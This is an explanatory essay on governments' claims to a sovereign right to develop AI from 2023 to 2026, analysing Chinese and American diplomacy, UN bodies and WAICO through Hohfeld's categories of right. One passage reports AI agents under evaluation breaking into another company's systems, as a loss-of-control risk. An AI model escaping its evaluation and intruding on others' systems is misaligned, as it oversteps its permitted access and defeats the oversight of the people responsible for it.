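# The claimed sovereign right to develop AI in state diplomacy, 2023–2026

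## What does it mean for a state to claim a right to develop AI?

Since 2023, governments have discussed common international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at a series of summits and at the United Nations (UN). Some proposals would limit what a country or its companies may build, on the grounds that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe far outside the country that made them. Many governments have responded by appealing to sovereignty, or to a right to develop AI. Speakers often do not distinguish between the two phrases, but they can refer to quite different demands.

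On 25 September 2025, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told a UN meeting in New York that all countries "have the right to AI development" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In February 2026, the American delegate to the UN General Assembly objected to a new UN panel of AI experts "with sovereignty in mind" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Ma wanted every country to have a share in the technology and in decisions about it, which other governments would have to grant. The American delegate wanted the UN to keep out, so she would get what she asked for if no international body took up AI again, while Ma would get almost nothing.

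Both were talking about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, two UN bodies set up by the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity and write one main report a year. The report must be "non-prescriptive", so it can present evidence to governments but not recommend what to do about it. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI governance. Neither body's remit includes military AI.

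The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with nearly 170 states present. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reviews the national statements and finds one recurring theme, access to AI technology, and very little about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new Co-Chairs must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before the UN reviews its digital policy in September 2027. Neither the Dialogue nor the IISP-AI, the UN's scientific panel on AI, can order a state to do anything.

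### Sovereignty in the UN Charter

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and its legal independence from other states. The state's own institutions make its law, and no outside authority can overrule them. The UN Charter protects both authority and independence in *Chapter I*, which forbids members to threaten or use force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Sovereign states still have obligations, and the same chapter requires members to carry out in good faith the duties they have accepted.

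Article 2(1) of the Charter bases the United Nations on the sovereign equality of its members. All states have the same legal standing, whatever their size or power. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, the votes against, from the United States and Paraguay, counted equally. But equal standing does not guarantee an equal part in every decision. The Charter also gives five states, including China and the United States, permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council. A government that claims all states must have the same say therefore needs an argument beyond their legal equality.

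Under Article 2(7), nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". This is probably the nearest thing in the Charter to the American objection, but it is narrow. It restrains the UN and does not limit what states may agree among themselves by treaty. It covers only what is *essentially* domestic, which leaves room to argue that some AI activity is not. It also has an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to the peace.

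### The 1986 declaration and whose right it names

A claimed right to develop AI also recalls the UN General Assembly's 1986 *Declaration on the Right to Development*. Under Article 1, the right belongs to "every human person and all peoples". States mainly have duties. They must co-operate to remove obstacles to development (Article 3), and Article 4 calls for international co-operation to give developing countries "appropriate means and facilities". The only right the Declaration expressly gives states is in Article 2(3), which makes it both their right and their duty to set national development policies aimed at the well-being of the whole population.

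The international lawyer Surya Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, traces the right to development to the 1950s and 1960s, when the UN debated it as a right of states to develop without outside interference. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that put the individual at the centre. The vote was 146 to 1, with 8 abstentions; the United States voted against. Subedi thinks the declaration can still be read as giving the right to states too, partly because it refers to "peoples", and even as letting states press claims against other states. But it is not legally binding, and Subedi notes that it does not clearly specify which obligations follow from the right.

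A government that wants to base a right to AI on the declaration must therefore show that a right held by people also belongs to the state that represents them. It must also show that the right covers one particular technology, since the declaration treats development as a broad economic, social, cultural and political process. Ma argued neither point, and the New York speech placed the right to AI development under the heading of sovereign equality.

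### Four kinds of right, five claims about AI

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld thought that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things and argued badly as a result. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the definitions in their modern form:

- A has a **liberty** to do something if A has no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on the beach. (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege".)
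- A has a **claim** that B do something if B owes A a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to wages.
- A has a **power** if A can change someone's liberties, claims or duties. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck creates a duty that did not exist a minute before.
- A has an **immunity** if others lack the power to change A's position. The US Congress cannot oblige citizens to kneel before a cross.

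The distinction between a liberty and a claim matters most for AI. Hohfeld illustrated it with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to let him. The man has a liberty to eat the salad, because he wrongs nobody by eating it. He has no claim against interference, because an owner who grips the dish so hard that he cannot get at the food does not wrong him.

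The salad example also applies to advanced chips. A country may be under no duty to refrain from building AI, but it does not follow that another country must sell it the chips. Hohfeld criticized Lord Lindley, an English judge, for this kind of inference. Lindley began with a person's liberty to deal with others, called it a right, and then assumed that everyone else had a duty not to prevent its exercise. There may be good reasons for such a duty, but Hohfeld's point was that it has to be justified on grounds of justice and policy, because the liberty alone does not imply it.

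These distinctions divide what governments say about AI into five claims. The last column of the table gives a question to ask about any speech.

| Claim | Hohfeld's type | What it puts on others | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedom to develop**: the state has no duty to refrain from building AI | Liberty | No duty on anyone; other states merely lack a claim that the country hold back | Would the speaker be content once no rule forbade the country to build? |
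| **Claim against obstruction**: others must not hinder the country's AI development | Claim to non-interference | A duty on every other state not to hinder, for instance by withholding chips | Does the speaker name something another state must stop doing? |
| **Claim to assistance**: richer states owe others technology, training or access | Claim to a good or service | A duty on richer states to provide it | Does the speaker name something another state must hand over? |
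| **Exclusive authority to regulate**: only a state's own government may set rules for AI built there | Power at home, immunity against outsiders | A duty on people and companies in the country to obey its government; outsiders lack the power to make rules there | Would the speaker still object if the outside rule matched the country's own law word for word? |
| **Claim to an equal say**: every state must have a part in writing international AI rules | Claim to take part; in a strong version, also an immunity from rules written without the country | A duty on whoever runs the negotiation to admit every state on equal terms | Would a seat at the table end the objection? |

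Speeches mix these claims. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records a speech by Iraq's delegate when the Assembly created the two AI bodies. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, the delegate stressed sovereignty but also called for capacity-building and the "full inclusion of developing countries". That is a claim to an equal say and, on its natural reading, to assistance. In February 2026, the American delegate told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, which suggests a claim to both exclusive authority ("regulate") and freedom to develop ("stifle").

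Ma's phrase, "the right to AI development", is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, rights concerning the holder's own conduct usually take the form "a right to do something", while rights concerning other people's conduct take the form "a right that someone else do something". Ma's phrase uses a noun instead of a verb, so a listener cannot tell from the wording alone whether China means that countries may build AI or that others must let them, or help them.

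A government can hold any one of the five without the rest. A state might insist that nobody hinder its AI programme yet be willing to accept international rules for it. Another might reject all outside rules and still consider itself free to cut off its rivals' chip supply.

Exclusive authority to regulate excludes only limits that a state has never accepted, so it leaves room for a binding limit even though it looks like the most absolute of the five. In a variation on the salad example, Hohfeld supposed that the man owns the salad and promises one other person, Y, never to eat it. The man loses his liberty to eat it with respect to Y but keeps it with respect to everyone else. Treaties work in much the same way. A government that promises other governments not to build a certain kind of system is using its authority, because making a binding promise is an exercise of a power. The nuclear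 non-proliferation treaty, which combines a right to peaceful use with a ban on weapons, rests on promises of this sort. But the variation also shows the weakness of a limit built on promises, since a state that stays outside the treaty owes its members nothing under it.

None of the five claims is the same as sovereign AI, which means AI capacity that a state owns, hosts or controls, and which depends on data centres, chips, models and engineers. A country with almost no computing power can be completely free to develop AI, in the sense that it breaks no rule by trying, and a government can buy a large data centre without asserting a right against anyone. The Co-Chairs of the first Global Dialogue were speaking of capacity when they observed, in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries *can* develop and govern AI.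 A minister who says "we must have our own AI" may only be announcing a spending plan.

### What a global risk limit would be

A global risk limit caps catastrophic AI risk, or the systems and activities that create that risk, and is meant to bind every state able to exceed it. It could take three forms.

**A probability ceiling** would cap the chance of catastrophe. Suppose ten states each run AI programmes with an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a global disaster. Each state may consider its own risk tolerable. But the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about one in 1,000 per year, and every country bears it, including those with no programme. A ceiling on the total would therefore have to be divided among the states whose programmes create the risk. It would also require estimates of each state's risk, and there is no agreed method for making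 them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Because the estimates would be so uncertain, whoever made them would have much of the real authority over how the ceiling was applied.

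**A capability or computing threshold** replaces the probability with something inspectors could check more easily. States might agree that nobody may train a model with more than a set number of calculations, or release one that shows a certain dangerous ability in testing until specified safeguards are in place. But the threshold only approximates the risk, so it could miss some dangerous systems and restrict some harmless ones.

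**A ban on a named activity** leaves other uses of AI unrestricted. After the first Dialogue, civil society groups asked for several such bans. The CADE Project's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI* lists them, including bans on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance, and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Only the last is plainly a limit on catastrophic risk. The other two mainly protect people from their own governments and from companies, and a state could accept or refuse them for entirely different reasons.

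### Why risk across borders puts the claims in dispute

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has given reasons to doubt that the effects of AI will stay where developers build it. If they did, a government could treat the whole subject as domestic. The Panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the Panel, a local failure of this kind could spread across national boundaries, and AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The incident shows agents getting out of one organisation and into another. That such a failure could also spread between countries is the Panel's inference, but a modest one, since computer networks cross borders.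 The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

Liberties have limits. The owner of a computer may use it as they please, but, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have no liberty to hack into someone else's machine with it. By the same reasoning, a state's freedom to develop AI may stop where the activity puts other states in serious danger. Part of the argument for this limit rests on sovereignty, because the endangered state is sovereign too, with the same legal standing and the same authority over its own territory. The danger to other states also makes Article 2(7) harder to invoke. Software that schedules hospital appointments is essentially domestic, but this is much less clear for a system that might escape its developer's control and operate anywhere.

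This does not refute the governments that assert a right to develop AI. They can reply that nobody has measured the danger, and that a limit drawn up today would favor the countries already ahead. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* stresses that governments that wait for firm evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed. How much risk one state may impose on others is again a question of justice and policy, the kind of question Hohfeld said had to be argued on its merits.

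Of the five claims, risk across borders most weakens freedom to develop and exclusive authority to regulate, at least for the most capable systems. It gives a state some justification for withholding chips from a dangerous project, but hardly any for refusing to help another country with crop forecasting. If anything, it strengthens the claim to an equal say, because people who would suffer from a disaster they did not help cause have an obvious reason to want to help set the limit.

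## What does China mean by equal rights to develop AI?

Chinese diplomats have phrased their claim in at least three ways. In 2023 they asked for equal rights to develop AI, in 2025 Ma spoke of "the right to AI development", and in July 2026 China claimed that every country has a right to choose its own path. A global risk limit that respects equal rights to develop AI might still breach a country's right to choose its own path. Over the same years, often in the same documents, China has also said that AI must stay under human control and that governments should test it for risk.

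### How the wording changed

The starting point is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which President Xi Jinping proposed that October. China wanted every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size, power or social system. The mention of social systems matters to China because, as a one-party state, it would expect to be excluded from any group of democracies.

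The phrase "equal rights" is compatible with a global limit on AI development, such as a maximum model size, if the limit is the same for every country, but not with a rule that lets countries with frontier AI keep it and forbids everyone else to build it. China also asked in the Initiative for "equal rules for all countries", which would make little sense if it wanted no rules.

China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". These are claims against obstruction, because China is demanding that other states stop doing something. The ministry did not name the United States, which had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

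The Initiative contains three more of the five claims. It calls on countries that supply AI abroad to respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws. This is a modest form of exclusive authority to regulate, and it applies to Chinese exporters as much as to American ones. The Initiative also calls for developing countries to get assistance and a larger voice in governance. China did not defend the freedom to develop AI, probably because no treaty in 2023 forbade anyone to build it.

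China then took the claim to assistance to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a Chinese draft on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution aims to narrow the gaps in AI between and within countries, in particular by raising the technological capabilities of developing ones, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The draft had over 140 sponsors and American support, ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. But the resolution is only a recommendation and doesn't oblige rich countries to provide chips or models, which must have made it easier to support.

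Five months later, in December 2024, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, returned to the subject of obstruction. He told the Security Council that ideological barriers undermine the right of all countries to use new technologies "on an equal footing", according to *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. He also attacked imposing on others "the rules formulated by a small number of countries". This second objection is about who wrote the rules, so it belongs with the claim to an equal say.

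China's conduct at the international AI summits roughly matches that objection. In *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, Kong (2025) writes that China did not endorse the second summit's declaration because it thought the framework left out its own views and those of developing countries. China then signed the third summit's declaration, in Paris in February 2025, with 60 other countries. A more inclusive process may have persuaded it to sign. The Paris declaration was also easy to sign, since an appeal for inclusive and sustainable AI requires little of a government whose companies build frontier systems.

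In July 2025 China published an Action Plan for global AI governance that called AI "an international public good" (Xinhua's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The phrase makes more sense as a demand that those who have AI share it, which is close to the claim to assistance, than as the economists' term. Economists use "public good" for things like a lighthouse, whose owner cannot keep passing ships from using it, whereas a company can quickly cut off a foreign customer's access to frontier AI.

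In Ma's New York speech two months later, the sentence after the one about a "right to AI development" partly clarifies that phrase. Ma said countries are entitled to take part in developing and governing AI, to contribute to decisions and to benefit from the results on an equal footing. Contributing to decisions repeats the claim to an equal say. Benefiting from the results comes close to a claim to assistance, since a country that builds no AI can benefit only if someone else shares it. Ma also told governments to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept". Washington defends its chip controls on national security grounds, so the speech also included the claim against obstruction.

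The biggest change came in July 2026, in a paper that China submitted to a new UN forum on the security of information technology. The paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), says every country has the right "to independently choose" its path of technological development, including in AI, and its AI technologies, products and services. The ministry placed this right under "digital sovereignty", which the ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents as a new principle and a successor to its older principle of cyber sovereignty.

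A uniform ceiling treats countries equally, but it closes some paths to all of them. A government with a right to choose its path could object to the ceiling even if it agreed with the content, just as a government with exclusive authority to regulate could. Elsewhere in the position paper, though, China seems to object mainly to rules that a country has not accepted. It says that no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others", that small circles should not replace international governance, and that states should write international rules that keep pace with the technology. A ceiling set by a treaty that China had joined would be consistent with all three positions.

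By September 2026 the right had narrowed largely to a right to buy. Fu told the Security Council on 23 September that countries may choose AI technologies, products and services according to their needs and the laws of the market (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). This version may be the most useful one for a country with no AI industry. It also suits China, which sells AI abroad and wants its customers to choose suppliers without American pressure.

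### The limits that China accepts

China's diplomats have called for human control of AI for about as long as they have called for equal access to it. Their statement to the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, included both demands, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Three months later, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked developers to ensure "that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also proposed testing AI by level of risk and managing it in tiers.

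"Human control" of a weapons system usually means that a person approves the decision to fire. In Xinhua's report, Fu's September 2026 call for humans to keep the final decision came in a passage on military AI. For a general-purpose model, the term has to mean that the people running the system can correct it or shut it down even when it is very capable, which is harder to achieve. The Initiative's wording covers this second meaning because it applies to all research and development, but it does not specify how to show that a system meets the standard.

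China's proposals on testing have become more specific. In 2023 it wanted "a testing and assessment system" without saying whose. In its 2026 position paper it asked for global standards for testing the risk levels of large AI models, which would have to cover Chinese models too. The state newspaper Global Times described these standards more narrowly, as covering *cybersecurity* risk (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*). If that reading is right, the tests would check whether a model can attack a power grid but might not check whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

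Even a broad test limits AI development only if it comes with a rule about what happens to a model that fails, for instance that its developer may not release it or must stop training it. China proposed no such rule in the position paper. Without one, a state could run every test, publish an alarming result and still train or release the model. Agreed tests would still be useful, because a threshold is hard to negotiate between governments that measure risk differently.

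China went further on institutions in 2023 than it has since. That year it supported discussions within the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI". Supporting discussions is a cautious commitment, but an institution that governs AI would be much stronger than the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. In more recent speeches, China has tended to call for a framework instead. Ma hoped in 2025 for one that would enjoy broad consensus and be built "gradually". In 2026 Fu showed more urgency, wanting it "at an early date" (早日).

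China also accepts that the Security Council has a part to play. Ma told the Council on 24 September 2025 that it is "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance", according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By contrast, the ambassador of Russia, another permanent member, told the Council in December 2024 that it was not the appropriate platform for AI, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). The Council is the only UN organ that could impose a limit on states without their agreement, though China could veto any limit on itself.

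In the Initiative, China also demands that AI technologies be available to the public on open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with its position that humans must always have control of AI. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall it. This hardly matters for a model that spots crop disease, but open release of the most capable systems would take away much of that human control, and the Initiative contains no exception for them.

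### What WAICO is, and whether it could bind anyone

China has founded an institution outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to promote AI cooperation and global AI governance.

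SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, describes the agreement more fully in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO's two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may also admit observers and set up working groups. The organisation upholds respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and any state may join.

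SESEC describes no voting rule, no power to make binding rules and no right to inspect members' AI programmes. WAICO's three priorities are providing training and technology to developing countries, matching AI suppliers with countries that want AI, and supporting the UN. On this description, WAICO mostly addresses the claim to assistance. The agreement also refers to mitigating risks, but an international body can bind its members only if they have given it that power, and a commitment to respect sovereignty makes a broad reading of WAICO's powers unlikely. If members did want the Council to adopt a limit, a consensus rule would let China block any limit on its own companies. Under majority voting, China might be outvoted by states that build no frontier AI but would bear part of the risk.

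Membership grew quickly. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). With Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, the total reached 37: sixteen states in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members, but India and the G7 countries are not.

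Most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities, and SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the gradual adoption of Chinese standards. The imbalance also limits what WAICO could do about catastrophic risk. If only its members accepted a ceiling on frontier AI, the ceiling would restrain China and hardly anyone else, since it wouldn't cover the American companies. China has little reason to want that, so WAICO is unlikely to produce a global risk limit unless the United States joins or accepts a parallel limit.

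### A claim for developing countries, or a case against chip controls?

China may be calling for equal rights to develop AI as a matter of principle, on behalf of countries that the AI boom could leave behind. Or it may be using the call to argue against American chip controls in language that gets votes at the UN, while leaving its own companies free to build what they like.

China has promised training to other countries, which suggests that it cares about more than chips, and it has done some of what it asks of others. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China runs with Zambia, held four open meetings and three workshops in its first two years, with nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). That is a small programme for a country of China's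 means. The models that Chinese companies give away are far more useful to a poor country than a workshop. American companies hope to earn back their spending by selling AI, while China offers similar technology free, according to the New York Times, as quoted by Tao and Sun. They also quote the Guardian's description of open models and low prices as the Chinese companies' general strategy, so the motive need not be generosity, but a ministry in Lusaka can use the models whatever the motive.

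Developing countries also have their own reasons to support the Chinese position. More than 140 states sponsored resolution 78/311, and they are unlikely to have done so just to help China buy chips. American restrictions can also affect countries they are not aimed at. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, report that on 12 June 2026 the US administration moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company abruptly suspended access to them worldwide. European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence. Obstruction no longer looks like a purely Chinese concern, since American allies can also lose access to a service without warning.

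The obstacles China singles out support the chip explanation. It objects to exclusive groups, coercive measures and severed supply chains, whereas most poor countries are held back by a lack of money, electricity and engineers. A ban on the sale of the best chips matters most to a buyer that could use tens of thousands of them, most obviously China. Fu has also complained of a "small yard and high wall" in a speech reported in KBC's *Chinese envoy urges balance between tech development and security*. The phrase echoes "small yard, high fence", Jake Sullivan's description of American technology controls when he was US national security adviser.

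The timing of China's statements also suggests that they respond to US restrictions. When the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, Fu thanked the United States for its positive role but strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal, made ten days earlier, to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported. The 2026 position paper came less than six weeks after the order on Anthropic's models. Global Times ran it under a headline about "equal AI sovereignty", a phrase that is not in the paper, and quoted an industry analyst who attributed American "suppression" to anxiety that China had caught up.

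In September 2026 Fu gave a security argument against exclusive circles that does not depend on fairness. According to Xinhua, he said they make split technical standards and incompatible systems more likely, which creates future security risks for everyone. The argument has some merit, because governments that cannot read each other's test results will respond badly to an incident that crosses borders. It is weaker when applied to chips. Withholding chips slows the buyer down, and if the danger comes from racing to build more capable systems, a slower competitor may reduce it. But the buyer may also respond by building its own chip industry and trusting nobody.

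China claims equal rights to develop AI, but it still regulates its own developers. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, lists interim measures on generative AI, a safety governance framework and a faster pace of law-making in Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. These are all national rules, which the Chinese government can change when it likes. In the Initiative and the position paper, China neither offers foreign inspectors access to its laboratories nor names a system that it would not build.

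China's claim probably reflects both principle and its dispute over chip controls, in different parts. The dispute does not explain the demands for assistance and an equal say well, and China would have to spend money and give up some influence if other states took those demands seriously. Only the chip controls explain the form of the demand for an end to obstruction. Whether that demand is also a matter of principle depends on whether China accepts that buyers have the same right against its own export restrictions.

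### Does the right give way to catastrophic risk?

China does not say in the Initiative, Ma's five principles or the position paper whether a country keeps its right to develop an AI system if the system could cause a catastrophe. The right and the risk appear in separate paragraphs, and China gives no rule for cases where they conflict.

The closest thing to a rule is a sentence from Sun's speech in Xi'an in August 2026: "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." It could mean that a country should not build a system it cannot make safe, but Sun had just compared development and security to the two wings of a bird, neither of which should be neglected, and that comparison gives neither priority. The sentence could equally be a prediction that accidents will set the industry back. Sun was clearer about the danger, and mentioned reports that some models could attack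 critical infrastructure.

Ma used firmer language in a speech to the Security Council in September 2025. Countries must strictly keep to "the bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Taken literally, a bottom line is a limit that no one may go below, so this one rules out any system that its makers cannot control, whatever rights they have. The next day, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, Ma asserted the right to AI development but did not mention the bottom line or any danger of losing control.

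Even if China does mean it literally, somebody must still decide whether a given system is controllable, and the builder's own government is the least likely to say no. China's preferred procedure gives it considerable influence over that decision. In the Initiative it asked for consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If consensus means that nobody objects, then any government that considers its own project safe, including China's or that of the United States, can block a common limit for everyone.

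At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, other governments took clearer positions than China on the pace of AI development (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Michael Kratsios of the White House said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to settle human control at the national level. Fu asked for better emergency response, cross-border cooperation and an early global framework, but in Xinhua's account took no position on whether anyone should slow down.

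## Why does the United States reject global governance of AI?

As late as 2024, the United States was leading the UN's work on AI. That March, it introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, and every member state joined the consensus. In a later Security Council debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Sierra Leone's foreign minister said the resolution had 120 co-sponsors and set out a common framework for safe and trustworthy AI. Under that framework, developers should design, test and deploy AI in keeping with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

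The resolution was only a recommendation, so it required little of the United States, but American diplomats had accepted that the UN was a proper place to agree on standards for AI. They held that view until the end of the Biden administration. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council briefing on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the briefing among the signature events of the American presidency of the Council that month. But in February 2026, the American delegate in the General Assembly objected to a UN panel of scientists.

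Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, American officials have given four reasons for keeping international bodies away from AI: sovereignty, innovation, American leadership, and distrust of the UN and China. They often give several in one speech, but each reason rules out different things. A government concerned with sovereignty can accept a limit it has agreed to, while one that wants to protect innovation would dislike the same limit even in its own law. A government determined to stay ahead will refuse any limit that lets a rival catch up. A government that distrusts only the UN might accept the limit from another body.

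### Vance in Paris: opportunity, not sovereignty

Vice President JD Vance announced the new position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Britain had started the summit series in 2023 to discuss AI safety, but Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, defended the position on grounds of innovation and leadership. He argued that restricting AI now would favor companies already in the market and paralyze a promising technology, and he promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

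Vance told the summit that "we need international regulatory regimes", as long as they foster AI and do not strangle it. This suggests that he did not object to outside authority as such. He disliked the content of existing rules, and he took his examples from Europe: the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Those examples fit badly with an argument from sovereignty. EU institutions made both laws to protect people in Europe. If every government has exclusive authority to regulate AI on its territory, Europeans may burden American companies there as heavily as they like. But Vance called such laws "onerous international rules" and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening restrictions on its technology companies. In effect, he was asking other governments to use less of their sovereignty, although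 he invited them to copy the American model only if it made sense for them.

Vance also expressed distrust of authoritarian states in the speech, accusing some of them of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). But he said that putting opportunity first did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", a line Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

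Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Britain did not sign either, but a government spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The British government thus wanted a more definite text, while Vance wanted governments to regulate less. Commentators who treat both refusals as a single revolt against international rules misread Britain's position.

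### From leadership to sovereignty

The White House published its AI Action Plan, drafted by its Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 23 July 2025. Two weeks later, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, summed up the plan as a national effort to remain the leader in AI and become "the global partner of choice" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). Kharon reported that he had already explained why partners matter at a Washington think tank, where he said it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on AI that was not American and perhaps came from an adversary.

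The plan also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In it, the White House complains that the UN, the G7 and others have promoted burdensome regulation, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape technical standards. It proposes to fight for American positions inside these bodies, which suggests that it still expected to win there, but two months later the United States rejected global governance of AI outright.

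Kratsios addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025 and "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He said the way to a flourishing future lay in the freedom of citizens, "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". This was the first major statement to rest on sovereignty. It excluded a body that stands above governments but not a treaty between them, since statesmen usually cooperate by making agreements.

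Kratsios also argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". On this view, a world of many independent governments is safer than one in which a single authority controls the technology. The argument is serious and doesn't depend on American interests, but Kratsios weakened it by calling concern about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation, since his own worry about AI-enabled conquest is a worry about catastrophe.

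At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, who would later co-chair the Scientific Panel, also appealed to sovereignty, but to argue the opposite. While Kratsios saw international bureaucracy as the threat to national independence, Bengio, according to the United Nations, warned governments not to cede "our collective human and national sovereignty" to AI companies or their models.

Supporters also took the speech as a promise of American dominance. *Kratsios On AI*, published by the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, interprets the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate AI policy to the United States and that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity". Every state can make the first claim under the UN Charter, but only one state can lead, and the principle of sovereign equality gives no basis for choosing which.

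### The vote against the Scientific Panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to the Scientific Panel. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate explained that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions. According to the United Nations, the American delegate raised two objections besides sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and she said that AI technologies would determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century.

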